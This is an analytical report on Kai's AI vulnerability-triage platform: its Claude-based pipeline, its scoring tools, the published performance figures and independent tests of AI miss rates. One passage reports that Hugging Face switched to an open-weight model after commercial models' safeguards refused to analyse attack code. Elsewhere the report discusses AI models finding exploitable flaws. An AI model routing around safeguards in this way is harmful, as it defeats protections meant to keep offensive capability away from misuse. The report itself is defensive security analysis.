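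Most of the added work is therefore on flaws that attackers have not used. Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. He concluded that the danger was real but "overhyped" relative to the evidence. VulnCheck sells data that help customers decide which flaws can wait, so this conclusion suits its business, just as alarm suits Kai's. The low rate is still an argument for good triage, because a company that could reliably pick out the 14 exploited flaws would have little reason to hurry with the other 1,047.

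Kai can help with only part of the backlog. Its agents can find the affected servers and arrange an update, but they cannot install a patch the software's maker has not written. Until the patch exists, a customer can only block access to the vulnerable component, isolate the machine or accept the risk.

### How long the best models stay out of attackers' hands

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos gave defenders a head start, whose value depends on how soon attackers can get something comparable. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, argued that attackers already had much of that capability. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In one test, all eight models recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million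 tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure usage). Most of them failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, and only one recovered the full explanation.

The test was much easier than the job Mythos had done. AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to search for it among a huge number of files. The prompts also asked the models to look for security problems, which may have encouraged them to find some. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran each model on that code three times. Of the six models whose results he lists, only one recognised the repair every time, and three got it wrong every time.

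Fort took this as support for his view that the system around a model, which is what AISLE sells, matters more than the model itself. His evidence supports this view reasonably well. A model that reports flaws in sound code would give a security team too many false positives to handle, and Fort says such false reports ended the bug bounty programme of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data. False positives matter less to an attacker, who can try the attack and see whether it works.

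The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail the leading ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't cut off a criminal who misuses it. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. European agencies began to report more attacks by AI agents around that time, though the timing alone does not show that better open-weight models caused the rise.

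### Who gains in the end

Antova accepts that attackers are ahead for now. In November 2026 she told Alspach that advances in the leading AI models would probably give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (between November 2027 and May 2028), provided that organisations invested in defending themselves at the speed of AI attacks. She did not expect an insurmountable catastrophe, and said it was up to security teams and their suppliers to work out how to use AI to their advantage.

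Security companies spent much of the past decade learning to detect stealthy intruders, but she said many AI attacks are "extremely noisy", because the attackers try to overwhelm the defences and don't care whether anyone notices. Google's analysts likewise found that the new automated tools are faster but less stealthy. If attacks are easy to see, a defender who can respond within seconds should stop many of them.

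There is a good argument for her long-run optimism. A software maker can check its code with the best available model before releasing it, and fix a flaw once for all its customers. Once they install the fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them, however good their AI becomes. Garrity, despite his doubts about the hype, thinks that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. If AI can find flaws faster than programmers create them, the number of flaws left to find should eventually fall.

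But Antova's forecast will hold only if defenders keep getting the best models before attackers do, software makers write patches as fast as AI finds flaws, and customers install them. Recently, the last two conditions have been the furthest from being met. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told Goldman that discovery was already outpacing patching and that the idea of fixing everything in time "just doesn't hold", particularly for industrial equipment. Tal Kollender, who founded the security company Remedio, said a tool like Mythos is an "incredibly expensive alarm" if nobody can act on what it finds. Both sell products that address this problem, but Verizon's data support their claims.

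Attackers can also be more careless than defenders. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A failed exploit does an attacker almost no harm, while a faulty patch can stop a company's shipments. Defenders will therefore probably keep testing and approving changes that attackers would simply try, and better models will not remove all of that delay.

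The noise may not last, either. The Italian team found that each of an agent's actions looked like normal traffic on its own, so defenders had to recognise the pattern across many of them. Espionage groups have good reasons to stay quiet, and nothing prevents them from using AI to do it. Attackers are noisy now because it works, and if defenders became good at stopping noisy attacks, some attackers would presumably take more care.

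The forecast is most believable for companies that control their own software and can update it within days, such as web browser makers. A six-month lead over open-weight models gives them plenty of time. The forecast is much less believable for the power plants and factories where Antova and Bolzoni began their careers. Antova called critical infrastructure an "Achilles heel" and expected a bumpy couple of years, longer than the 12 to 18 months in her forecast. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year could learn of a flaw a week after a shutdown and keep running the old software for almost a year. By then, attackers could have been able to download a model capable of finding the flaw for five months.

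## How the platform turns scanner reports into decisions

Kai's platform takes in reports from a customer's security tools and produces a ranked list of real weaknesses, each with a plan to remove it and an owner to carry out the plan. Most public information about the steps in between comes from Anthropic's case study, in which Bolzoni explains the design. The case study is promotional and contains little about how the platform might fail, so readers have to infer the weak points from the design and from other companies' descriptions of similar systems.

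### Collecting the data

The platform draws on scanners, logs, asset inventories and threat feeds. For the drug manufacturer's shipping server, a scanner reports a vulnerable image component. The inventory shows what the server does and who owns it, the logs show who connects to it, and a threat feed shows whether attackers have started using the flaw.

The records are often hard to match with one another. One product may identify the server by name, another by its network address, and a third by a number the cloud provider assigned. Addresses also change, so a scan from March and a log entry from June with the same address may describe two different machines.

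Missing data is a bigger problem, because later stages can't make up for it. If a server is absent from the inventory and no scanner checks it, Kai has nothing to investigate. Kai partly addresses this by passively looking for unmanaged machines on office and industrial networks, according to *Kai Agentic AI Platform*, an entry in CybersecTools' directory of security products. Outdated data can do just as much harm. If an engineer connected a server to the internet last week but the inventory still shows no connection, the agents could reason correctly and still dismiss a dangerous flaw.

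### Cleaning and merging the records

All of this data passes through what Anthropic calls the harness before it reaches a language model. The harness is a layer of deterministic code, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. Programmers can test the rules in advance, and if a record goes missing, they can find the rule that removed it.

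The harness cleans the data, for example by putting dates and version numbers into one format. It then removes duplicates and validates the records, which might mean rejecting any that don't name a machine. Finally, it splits the data into pieces, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

Removing duplicates early saves a great deal of work. Suppose 10,000 of the manufacturer's machines have the same flawed image component. The scanner will produce 10,000 findings, and an analyst investigating each one separately at Bolzoni's rate of 10 to 20 a day would need 500 to 1,000 working days. But most of the investigation is the same for every machine. A model needs to work out only once what the flaw allows, which versions have it, and what an attack requires. If it concludes that an attack works only on machines that accept images from outside, ordinary code can look up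 which of the 10,000 do. At a hypothetical 10 cents per investigation, the model bill would fall from $1,000 to 10 cents.

The 10,000 findings can still differ in ways that matter. For example, 9,990 of the machines might open only the company's own logo, while ten open files from customers. If the harness lost this difference when it merged the findings, it would give every machine the same verdict, which would be wrong for some of them. Merging also makes mistakes more serious, since a wrong answer to the shared question affects 10,000 machines instead of one. Anthropic acknowledges that, at Kai's scale, a single model error can spread through the pipeline and leave a real weakness in place. It would make sense to use some of the savings to check shared answers twice, but Anthropic does not say whether Kai does this.

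Dividing the data can cause errors that are harder to notice. A supplier's notice might describe a flaw on its first page and state on its fourth that the flaw affects only machines with a certain option switched on. If those pages end up in separate pieces, the model could read the warning without the exception.

### What the Claude models do

The harness passes the prepared data to Anthropic's Claude models, which do the work that fixed rules do badly. They analyse contradictory findings and extract facts from free text, such as suppliers' notices and researchers' reports. A model might read three paragraphs about the image component and produce a short record of the vulnerable versions, the conditions for an attack, and the version that fixes the flaw. Later stages can use that record like any other data.

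Kai divides the work between Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, the more capable and more expensive model. Anthropic says each task goes to the model that suits it best, but doesn't say which tasks go to which model. Presumably Sonnet does most of the routine extraction and Opus handles the harder cases. If Opus cost five times as much per task and received one task in ten, the average cost would be 1.4 times Sonnet's price (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), compared with five times if Opus did every task. However, Sonnet may be given a hard case that looks easy and get it wrong.

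A model may also refuse a task. SANS, which trains security professionals, reported on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Safeguards stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models to examine the attacker's commands, so it switched to an open-weight model. Sorting scanner findings is less likely to trigger a refusal than examining live attack code, but Kai's agents also have to work out how an attacker could exploit a weakness, which could trigger one.

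Kai reaches the models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to models from several AI developers within Amazon's cloud. The choice of service matters because a list of a company's unrepaired weaknesses and the affected machines would be extremely useful to an attacker. Bolzoni called the choice "a security decision in its own right". Bedrock came with access controls, monitoring and a compliance framework that Kai's customers could approve, and it reduced the number of suppliers handling their data. These controls protect the data and help auditors, but they do not affect whether a model's answer is right.

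### How Kai chose Claude

Kai's team compared models side by side on typical exposure management tasks and measured six things:

- **Extraction accuracy:** how often the model takes the right facts from a document.
- **Format compliance:** how often the answer arrives in the required structure, which matters because ordinary code may have to read it next.
- **Hallucination rate:** how often the model invents something, such as a version number that appears nowhere in the source.
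- **Latency:** how long the answer takes.
- **Cost:** how much the model charges for the work.
- **Clean-up:** how much correction each result needs from a person.

These are sensible criteria, but Kai and Anthropic have not published the scores, the number of tests or the names of the losing models. Bolzoni said Claude stood out for its "consistency" across large and varied inputs. Outsiders can't tell by how much Claude won, or whether it would beat the models available now.

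The list also omits how often the system dismisses a real weakness, which is probably the measure that matters most to a customer. A model can extract every fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Bolzoni said that the CISOs he spoke with would not act on findings from a system that fell short of their best analysts. To check whether Kai meets that standard, they would have to give Kai and those analysts the same scanner findings and count the real weaknesses each missed.

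### Deciding which findings are real

Kai's investigative agents combine the evidence about each weakness and separate real exposures from noise. Anthropic gives little detail about how they do it, but Red Hat, an open-source software company, has described a comparable system. Red Hat's system starts with a known vulnerability and a list of the components in a container image, which is an application packaged with everything it needs to run. A language model reads public information about the vulnerability and writes a checklist to test whether an attack would work on this application. An agent goes through the checklist using tools that search the application's code. Another agent weighs the results and gives a verdict with a reason, for example that the application never runs the vulnerable code.

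Engineers call this last property code reachability. An image-processing component may contain hundreds of functions, and an application that uses it only to shrink photographs may never call the one with the flaw. A scanner will report the flaw anyway. Red Hat's claim that its system can definitively determine whether the flawed code is reachable seems too strong, because some programs choose which function to call only while they are running, and a search of the code can miss those calls.

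A wrong dismissal can also last a long time. Red Hat's system records false positives in a file that other tools use to suppress the alert. If programmers later add a feature that calls the vulnerable function, a correct dismissal becomes wrong. Kai says its platform works continuously, but it has not explained what would make its agents reopen a dismissed finding.

Elastic, which makes search and security software, uses Claude to sort vulnerability reports and splits the analysis into eight stages because each can go wrong in a different way. Separate stages make errors easier to locate, but the errors accumulate. If a pipeline had six stages and each was independently right 99% of the time, all six would be right only 94% of the time. Out of a million findings, about 59,000 would have an error in at least one stage. Some of those errors would be harmless, and a later stage could catch others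 if it checked the earlier work.

Elastic's system also tries to reproduce the reported flaw on a temporary machine that lasts 30 minutes. A successful attack is better evidence than reasoning from the code, but a failed attack proves less because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Anthropic refers to "validated exposures" in Kai's pipeline but does not say whether the agents attempt attacks.

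### The public scores for ranking weaknesses

Kai then scores the remaining exposures. According to Anthropic, it considers network reachability (whether an attacker can send traffic to the machine), chaining (whether an attacker can combine several flaws) and real-world exploitability. Kai's formula is not public, so outsiders can't check how it weights each factor. Three public tools deal with parts of the same problem.

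The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage an attack could do. The published score is normally the same for every company and machine, and a high score doesn't mean anyone is exploiting the flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that fixing every flaw that scores 7.0 or higher could mean dealing with more than half of all published vulnerabilities, although attackers will use only a small fraction of them.

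The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Empirical Security helped create, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the machine-learning model uses about 1,400 inputs, including published attack code and threat intelligence. The version released in June 2026 covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. It scored 0.633 on a test where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1. The previous version scored 0.514.

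A low EPSS score can be misleading because it covers only 30 days. A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation in each 30-day period would have about a 22% chance over twelve periods (1 − 0.98¹²), assuming the periods were independent. The score also covers exploitation anywhere, so it is not the probability of an attack on a particular company.

The third tool is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the list of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A listing is strong evidence of danger, but CrowdStrike notes that CISA adds flaws only after attacks have begun. In mid-June 2026, the security company Defused reported attacks on three flaws in Fortinet's FortiSandbox, which examines suspicious files. All three had a CVSS score of 9.8. CISA added two of them on July 16, about a month later, and gave federal civilian agencies three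 days to fix them. The third was still not listed when SANS reported on the additions.

All three tools cover only published vulnerabilities, so they don't help with a default password or a badly configured server. They also contain no information about a company's own network. The Hacker News' *Frontier AI* (2026) argues that advanced AI models are pushing companies beyond these scores and towards exposure management, which adds that information.

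### Why a less severe flaw can come first

Suppose the drug manufacturer has an old archive server with a flaw that gives an attacker complete control. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.8, but the server is not connected to the internet and accepts traffic from only a few other machines. The shipping server has a milder flaw, with a score of 5.8, that lets anyone on the internet make the server send requests to other machines.

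The table multiplies each flaw's severity by its EPSS probability and by the chance that an attacker can reach the machine. The numbers are invented, and this is not Kai's formula.

| | Archive server | Shipping server |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS) | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Probability of exploitation (EPSS) | 10% | 8% |
| Chance that an attacker can reach it | 1% | 100% |
| Product | 0.0098 | 0.464 |

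A list sorted by severity would put the archive server first, but here the shipping server scores about 47 times higher. The exact ratio means little, because CVSS does not measure damage in money and the 1% is a guess. The order is more reliable, because the chance of reaching the archive server would have to be about 47%, rather than 1%, for the two scores to be equal.

Chaining the two flaws could raise the severity that far. If the archive server accepts traffic from the shipping server, an outsider could use the milder flaw to send an attack through the shipping server and take control of the archive. The company should still fix the shipping server first, because that closes the route, but a severity of 5.8 greatly understates the danger.

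Attackers do combine flaws in this way. In July 2026, SANS described two flaws in WordPress, the website software, that together let someone without an account run commands on the server. One was critical and the other moderate. WordPress 6.9 had both, but 6.8 had only the moderate one, so the moderate flaw was much more dangerous on sites running 6.9.

Software has a clear advantage over an analyst in finding exposures that an attacker could combine. A thousand exposures can form 499,500 pairs, and an attack may use more than two exposures. But the software needs an accurate map of the network. If the map lacks a connection, the agents could miss a dangerous chain, and if it shows a connection that no longer exists, they could put a harmless flaw at the top of the list.

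### Handing the plan to an owner

For each confirmed exposure, the platform writes a remediation plan and sends it to the responsible owner, with a ticket to track the work. The plan doesn't have to include a patch. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Astelia, another company that ranks weaknesses by reachability, also recommends changing settings or dividing up the network. The drug manufacturer could break the chain by blocking traffic from the shipping server to the archive, probably long before it could test an update for such an old machine. Kai can also produce rules for detecting attacks on the weakness, and for some findings it prepares the repair as well.

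The ticket still has to reach the right person. Palo Alto Networks, a large security supplier, lists the need for good asset and ownership data as the limitation of exposure management. The manufacturer's inventory, for example, named a team that no longer existed. Kai advertises that its platform can reconcile ownership records across large inventories. It might do this by checking who pays for a server or who last changed its software. If it gets the owner wrong, the ticket could sit for weeks with an unrelated team, even if the investigation took only minutes.

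The last step is to verify the repair. A reliable check has to test whether the attack is still possible, because repeating the original scan may not be enough. If the engineer removed the danger by switching off image uploads, the scanner would still report the component because its version number would not have changed. If he installed the new version but forgot to restart the application, the scanner might find the new version on the disk while the old one was still running.

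### Other advertised uses

Kai advertises the platform for many other jobs. CybersecTools and Kovacs give similar lists, which include:

- writing and adjusting the rules that detect attacks
- linking threat reports to a company's own machines and software
- using software inventories to assess machines without waiting for a scan to finish
- reducing the permissions of programs that have more access than they need
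- working out in advance how someone might attack a system
- moving logs with no security value to cheaper storage
- checking evidence that a company complies with regulations.

Most of these jobs involve matching messy records to the right machine or program, so the same design could plausibly extend to them. But the consequences of a mistake vary. Removing a permission that a program needs could stop it from working, and moving the wrong logs could slow the investigation of a later break-in.

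### Whether Kai replaces other tools

In its launch release, Kai described the platform as a rebuild "from first principles" rather than an upgrade to existing security products. N47 likewise says the platform replaces fragmented tools. CybersecTools says the platform does this as a "reasoning layer above existing security infrastructure", which is hard to reconcile with replacing that infrastructure.

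A customer could test the claim by asking which contracts it could cancel. It would have to keep most of the tools that supply Kai with data or carry out Kai's actions, such as scanners and firewalls, but could probably drop products that only merge scanner results, rank findings or assign tickets. Kai's new search for systems exposed to the internet might replace one of the tools that supply data, and its software inventories could eventually reduce the need for some scans.

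Bolzoni says that Kai, unlike many older security platforms, had no earlier design to work around because advanced AI models already existed when it started. That is true of Kai's own code, but its customers' data still comes from older products. This is a large part of why the platform needs a harness to clean and merge the data. The phrase "agentic layer", from Cybercrime Magazine's *Kai* (2026), describes the design better than "replacement".

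Adding Kai on top of existing tools is an extra cost at first, but it is easier to try than a replacement. The customer can compare Kai's verdicts with its own analysts' for a few months and stop using Kai if the results are poor. A refinery that had replaced its scanners and firewalls with products from a company founded in 2025 would find it much harder to go back.

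## What the published performance figures show

According to Anthropic's case study, Kai's platform triaged 250 million vulnerabilities in 20 hours and 2.5 million findings from container images within an hour, saved about 3 million hours of work a year, and cut the response time to new attacks from days or weeks to minutes. Anthropic did not publish how often Kai's verdicts were right or how anyone checked them.

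### 250 million findings in 20 hours

Twenty hours is 72,000 seconds, so Kai processed about 3,500 findings a second. It dismissed 83% of them as benign, which left 42.5 million.

A language model almost certainly did not investigate each of the 250 million findings separately. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of about 60 cents for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate one finding. At that price, 250 million investigations would cost about $150 million, more than Kai has raised. Kai's harness must have merged most of the findings or settled them with fixed rules, so the AI probably made far fewer than 250 million decisions. If each decision covered 10,000 findings on average, for example, the AI would have made 25,000 decisions.

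The same reasoning applies to the 42.5 million findings that remained. Analysts would need at least two million working days to investigate them one by one, but a single update can remove thousands of findings at once. Anthropic says Kai triggered automatic repairs for the exploitable ones, but doesn't say how many repairs that took or whether all the findings came from one customer. A company with 100,000 machines would need 2,500 findings on each to reach the total, so the figure may combine several customers or repeated scans.

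### 2.5 million findings from container images

The container figure is more specific and comes from one unnamed Global 1000 company. It concerns software composition analysis (SCA), which lists the third-party components in software and matches them against known vulnerabilities. The company had 5,000 container images with an average of 500 findings each. Kai dismissed 99.5% of the findings, leaving 12,500, or an average of 2.5 per image. Ten analysts could investigate those in roughly three to six months, but would have needed decades for the original queue. This is a very useful result if the dismissals were right.

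Kai kept 17% of the findings in the larger batch but only 0.5% of the container findings. Container images often include software that the application never runs, which could explain much of the difference. Kai may also have used a stricter test for containers. A customer can't use either percentage to predict results on its own systems.

Anthropic also describes the container result in two incompatible ways. At the top of the case study, it writes that Kai eliminated 99.5% of the *findings* as false positives, but in a list further down, it writes that Kai eliminated 99.5% of the *false positives*. The first description would leave 12,500 of the 2.5 million findings. To estimate what the second would leave, we need the share of findings that are real. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked 113 scanner findings by hand and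 confirmed nine, or 8%. If 8% of the 2.5 million findings were real, removing 99.5% of the false positives would leave 11,500 false findings and up to 200,000 real ones, a total of up to about 17 times as many as under the first description.

If Kai's system works, it can't have removed exactly 99.5% of all findings and exactly 99.5% of the false ones, because it would then have removed 99.5% of the real ones too. The figure probably refers to all findings, since Anthropic repeats that description when it explains the result in detail. That is also the weaker claim, because anyone can count how many findings a system dismissed, but measuring the share of false positives it removed requires knowing which findings were false.

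### Three million hours a year

At Bolzoni's pace of 24 to 48 minutes per investigation, one pass over 2.5 million findings would take between 1 million and 2 million hours. To reach 3 million hours, Kai must have assumed more time per finding (72 minutes), more than one pass a year, or a steady supply of new findings. Anthropic refers to engineering as well as security hours, so the total may also include time engineers would have spent on tickets.

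Other estimates of the time per finding are lower. Shi and colleagues' expert reviewers took about 30 minutes per case, and at that rate 2.5 million findings would take 1.25 million hours. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning about a possible programming mistake. At that rate, the same number of findings would take 420,000 to 830,000 hours.

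The bigger problem is the word "saved", which implies that people would otherwise have done the work. Three million hours is the annual work of about 1,500 full-time employees, and it is very unlikely that the customer had that many people sorting container findings. A company with 20 analysts on the job could save at most about 40,000 hours a year. Analysts would also have merged duplicates rather than investigate the same component thousands of times. Kai was still valuable because it examined findings that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

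### Response within minutes

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that many companies install. Anthropic says that when one such attack became known, Kai identified the affected machines, wrote instructions for dealing with it and started searching for signs of intruders, all within a few minutes.

This is plausible, because a platform that already has a list of every component can search it almost instantly, though "all affected assets" can only mean the ones in Kai's data. But the measured time starts after somebody else has discovered the attack and ends when Kai delivers a plan, so it excludes installing the fix. If planning used to take three days and installing the fix takes another five, cutting the planning to five minutes reduces the total from eight days to about five.

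### Why the dismissal rate can't show that Kai is safe

To know whether dismissals are safe, a customer needs the false-negative rate, which is the share of real weaknesses that the system dismisses. The dismissal rate can't show this, because a useless program that dismissed every finding would have a rate of 100%.

Suppose 12,500 of the 2.5 million container findings are real. Kai keeps 12,500 findings, but 250 of them are false, and it has dismissed 250 real ones:

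| | Kai keeps | Kai dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12,250 | 250 | 12,500 |
| False | 250 | 2,487,250 | 2,487,500 |
| Total | 12,500 | 2,487,500 | 2,500,000 |

Kai has made 500 mistakes in 2.5 million decisions, so it is right 99.98% of the time. But it has dismissed 2% of the real weaknesses, and an attacker may need only one of them. The accuracy looks impressive mainly because real weaknesses are so rare that a program that dismissed every finding would be right 99.5% of the time.

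The result also depends on the base rate, the share of findings that are real. If that share were 8%, as in Zhou and colleagues' sample, there would be 200,000 real findings, and Kai would have kept at most 12,500 of them and missed at least 94%. This isn't evidence that Kai missed so many, because the sample came from 16 open-source projects, which may contain much less unused software than a large company's containers. But without the base rate, readers can't tell from the published 99.5% dismissal rate whether the system is excellent or terrible.

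### How to check the dismissed findings

A customer could estimate the miss rate by investigating a random sample of the findings Kai dismissed. If analysts checked 30,000 of them and three turned out to be real, that would suggest about 250 real weaknesses among all 2,487,500 dismissed findings. Together with the 12,250 real weaknesses Kai kept, that would make about 12,500, of which Kai would have missed 2%.

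The sample has to be large because the mistakes are rare. In this example, analysts who checked only 1,000 dismissed findings would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. That would be weak reassurance, because when a random sample of *n* items contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 findings, that is 0.3%, or about 7,500 missed weaknesses, so Kai could pass the check while missing 38% of the real ones.

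Checking 30,000 findings would take 1,500 to 3,000 working days. As a quicker test, the customer could add findings it already knows are real, such as weaknesses its own testers have exploited, and see whether Kai keeps them. If it added 150 and Kai kept them all, Kai's miss rate on such weaknesses would probably be below 2%. Known weaknesses may be easier to recognise than the rest, so this test can't fully replace checking a random sample.

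The customer could also check Kai's decisions instead of individual findings. If the 2.5 million findings came down to 5,000 separate decisions, analysts could review them all in 250 to 500 working days. This would also avoid a flaw in the calculation above, which assumes that mistakes are independent. When one decision covers thousands of findings, mistakes come in large groups, and a random sample can easily miss a whole group or hit it several times.

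The analysts should not know what Kai decided. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and showed some of them verdicts from Microsoft's AI agent. When the verdict on a malicious email was wrongly "harmless", those analysts missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. Bono invented the wrong verdicts because the agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails. The result still suggests that an audit could overlook nearly half of Kai's mistakes if reviewers knew they were looking at dismissed findings. Mixing in some findings that Kai kept, and hiding all the verdicts, would solve this problem.

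Reviewers also disagree when no AI is influencing them. In Shi and colleagues' project, a second reviewer confirmed only 88% of the labels without changes. Supporting a claim about a 2% miss rate would therefore require at least two reviewers for each finding and a way to settle disagreements.

### What independent tests have found

Several research groups have measured how many false reports AI removes and how many real ones it wrongly removes. Shi and colleagues, from Purdue University and Red Hat, ran the test closest to Kai's container work. They gave agents 75 cases in which a software project used a component with a known vulnerability, and asked whether the project was affected. Experts had judged that it was in 22 of them. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task with C and C++ programs, using 18 exploitable cases, 18 that were not exploitable and 18 with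 no known vulnerability. Du and colleagues used 433 warnings from Tencent's bug-finding software, 105 of which were real.

Two other tests used alerts about possible attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) included a set of 50 real and 50 false alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of activity recorded on a simulated company network and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack.

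The table shows selected results, some of them calculated from the published scores.

| Test | System | False reports removed | Real ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 12% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 27% |
| Barsch and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 46% |
| Barsch and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 with four reviewing agents | 100% | 20% |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 with conventional code analysis | 94% | 12% |
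| Du and colleagues | GPT-4o with conventional code analysis | 98% | 25% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 0% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | AIDA, a team of agents | 99% | 3% |

In both tests on software components, the systems missed at least 12% of the real weaknesses. If Kai missed 12% of 12,500 weaknesses, about 1,500 would stay open. Kai also appears to dismiss findings more readily than most of these systems. Claude Opus 4.6 removed 89% of the false reports. At that rate, about 280,000 false findings would have remained in the container batch, whereas Kai left 12,500 findings in total. Kai's data may have been easier, or its system better, but dismissing more of the real findings would also shorten the list.

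The Tencent results are the best independent support for Kai's design. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 removed 26% of the false warnings and missed 17% of the real mistakes. When conventional software first worked out which paths through the code could lead to the reported problem, the same model removed 94% and missed 12%. The software around a model can therefore help it remove more false warnings while missing fewer real mistakes, which is what Kai's harness is meant to do.

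Having other agents review the work also helps, though not always. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, which missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. In one design, the agent reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 mistakes but turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. The researchers' own system, AIDA, missed only 3% of the attack alerts. In AIDA, one agent has to commit to a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it to a person.

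That result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2% of the attack alerts. AIDA wasn't given this information and had to work out each answer, but the test mostly measured whether it could recognise one kind of web server scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score also needs some caution, because missing none of 50 real alerts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The researchers had also supplied the agent with the relevant network recording, whereas Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to find the evidence themselves.

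Four of the five common agent designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned no records. They treated the lack of records as evidence that nothing was wrong. Kai's agents could make the same mistake if a customer's inventory is incomplete.

Barsch and colleagues found that an agent can also wrongly dismiss a flaw by checking the wrong version of a component. In nine of the 32 exploitable cases they reviewed by hand, the agent examined a newer version in which the flaw was already fixed and concluded that the program was safe. Every reviewing agent accepted that conclusion. The researchers had not forced the agents to use the right version and expect that doing so would improve the results. Kai could prevent this error with ordinary code that selects the right version before a model starts work, but reviewing agents alone may not catch it.

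### People working with AI

Studies of analysts who use AI are more favourable. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone AI's software. Those with the software were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone belongs to the alliance and supported the study, but the alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content. People still reached the conclusions in this study, whereas Bolzoni describes Kai's use of AI as "a fully autonomous system".

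Bono's trial is closer to Kai, because Bono also estimated what happens when the agent closes reports as harmless by itself. Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and 83% of that gain came from no longer looking at what the agent had dismissed. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the agent's miss rate, which Kai hasn't published for its own agents. When Bono assumed an agent that missed one malicious email in five, analysts and agent together caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 11 of the emails were malicious.

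The people working alone missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. N47 says Kai works with "human expert accuracy" but gives no measurement. If experts do as badly on the kind of work Kai does, matching their accuracy would be a modest standard.

### What conventional analysis removes

Reachability analysis, which checks whether an application ever uses the flawed code, can remove some of the noise in scanner reports without AI. It reduced Zhou and colleagues' 113 findings to 42 and kept all nine real ones. An automated version cut 121 findings to 31 in 12 projects written in the programming language Go. In *From Noise to Signal*, Pu, Ying and Gu (2026) estimated that 68% of the possible effects of vulnerabilities in npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, involve code that can't run. Their tool removed 94% of the false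 positives from npm's own checker.

Shi and colleagues got worse results on 30 Go cases, where a widely used scanner's reachability setting reduced false reports from 22 to 15 but also removed one of the seven real ones. Such tools need to know exactly which function contains the flaw. Zhou and colleagues found that public notices outside Go usually give this only in ordinary text, if at all. A language model can read that text, so AI should help most where conventional tools lack this data.

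This makes "99.5% dismissed" a poor measure of what Kai's AI adds. If 12,500 of the 2.5 million findings were real and a conventional tool removed 94% of the false ones, about 162,000 findings would remain. The fair comparison is between those 162,000 findings and Kai's 12,500. Kai's list would still be about one-thirteenth as long, which could justify Kai's price. A weaker conventional tool would make Kai's contribution larger.

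### What a buyer could measure

A buyer would learn most from a trial on its own data, because the share of real findings varies so much between datasets. The buyer could include at least 150 weaknesses it knows are real, then have analysts check samples of both the kept and the dismissed findings without seeing Kai's verdicts. It should separate the results for containers, servers and its own code, because a good average could hide a high miss rate in one of them.

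The buyer should also run the same findings through Kai twice. In Shi and colleagues' test, the share of real cases that Claude Opus 4.6 caught had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points across three runs. If Kai's verdicts vary as much, some dismissals depend partly on chance. Findings on which the two runs disagree would be good ones for an analyst to review.

In the same test, about 2% of runs hit a ten-minute time limit before Kai reached a judgment. At that rate, a batch of 250 million findings would leave 5 million unjudged, and it matters a great deal whether the platform sends those to a person or counts them as benign.

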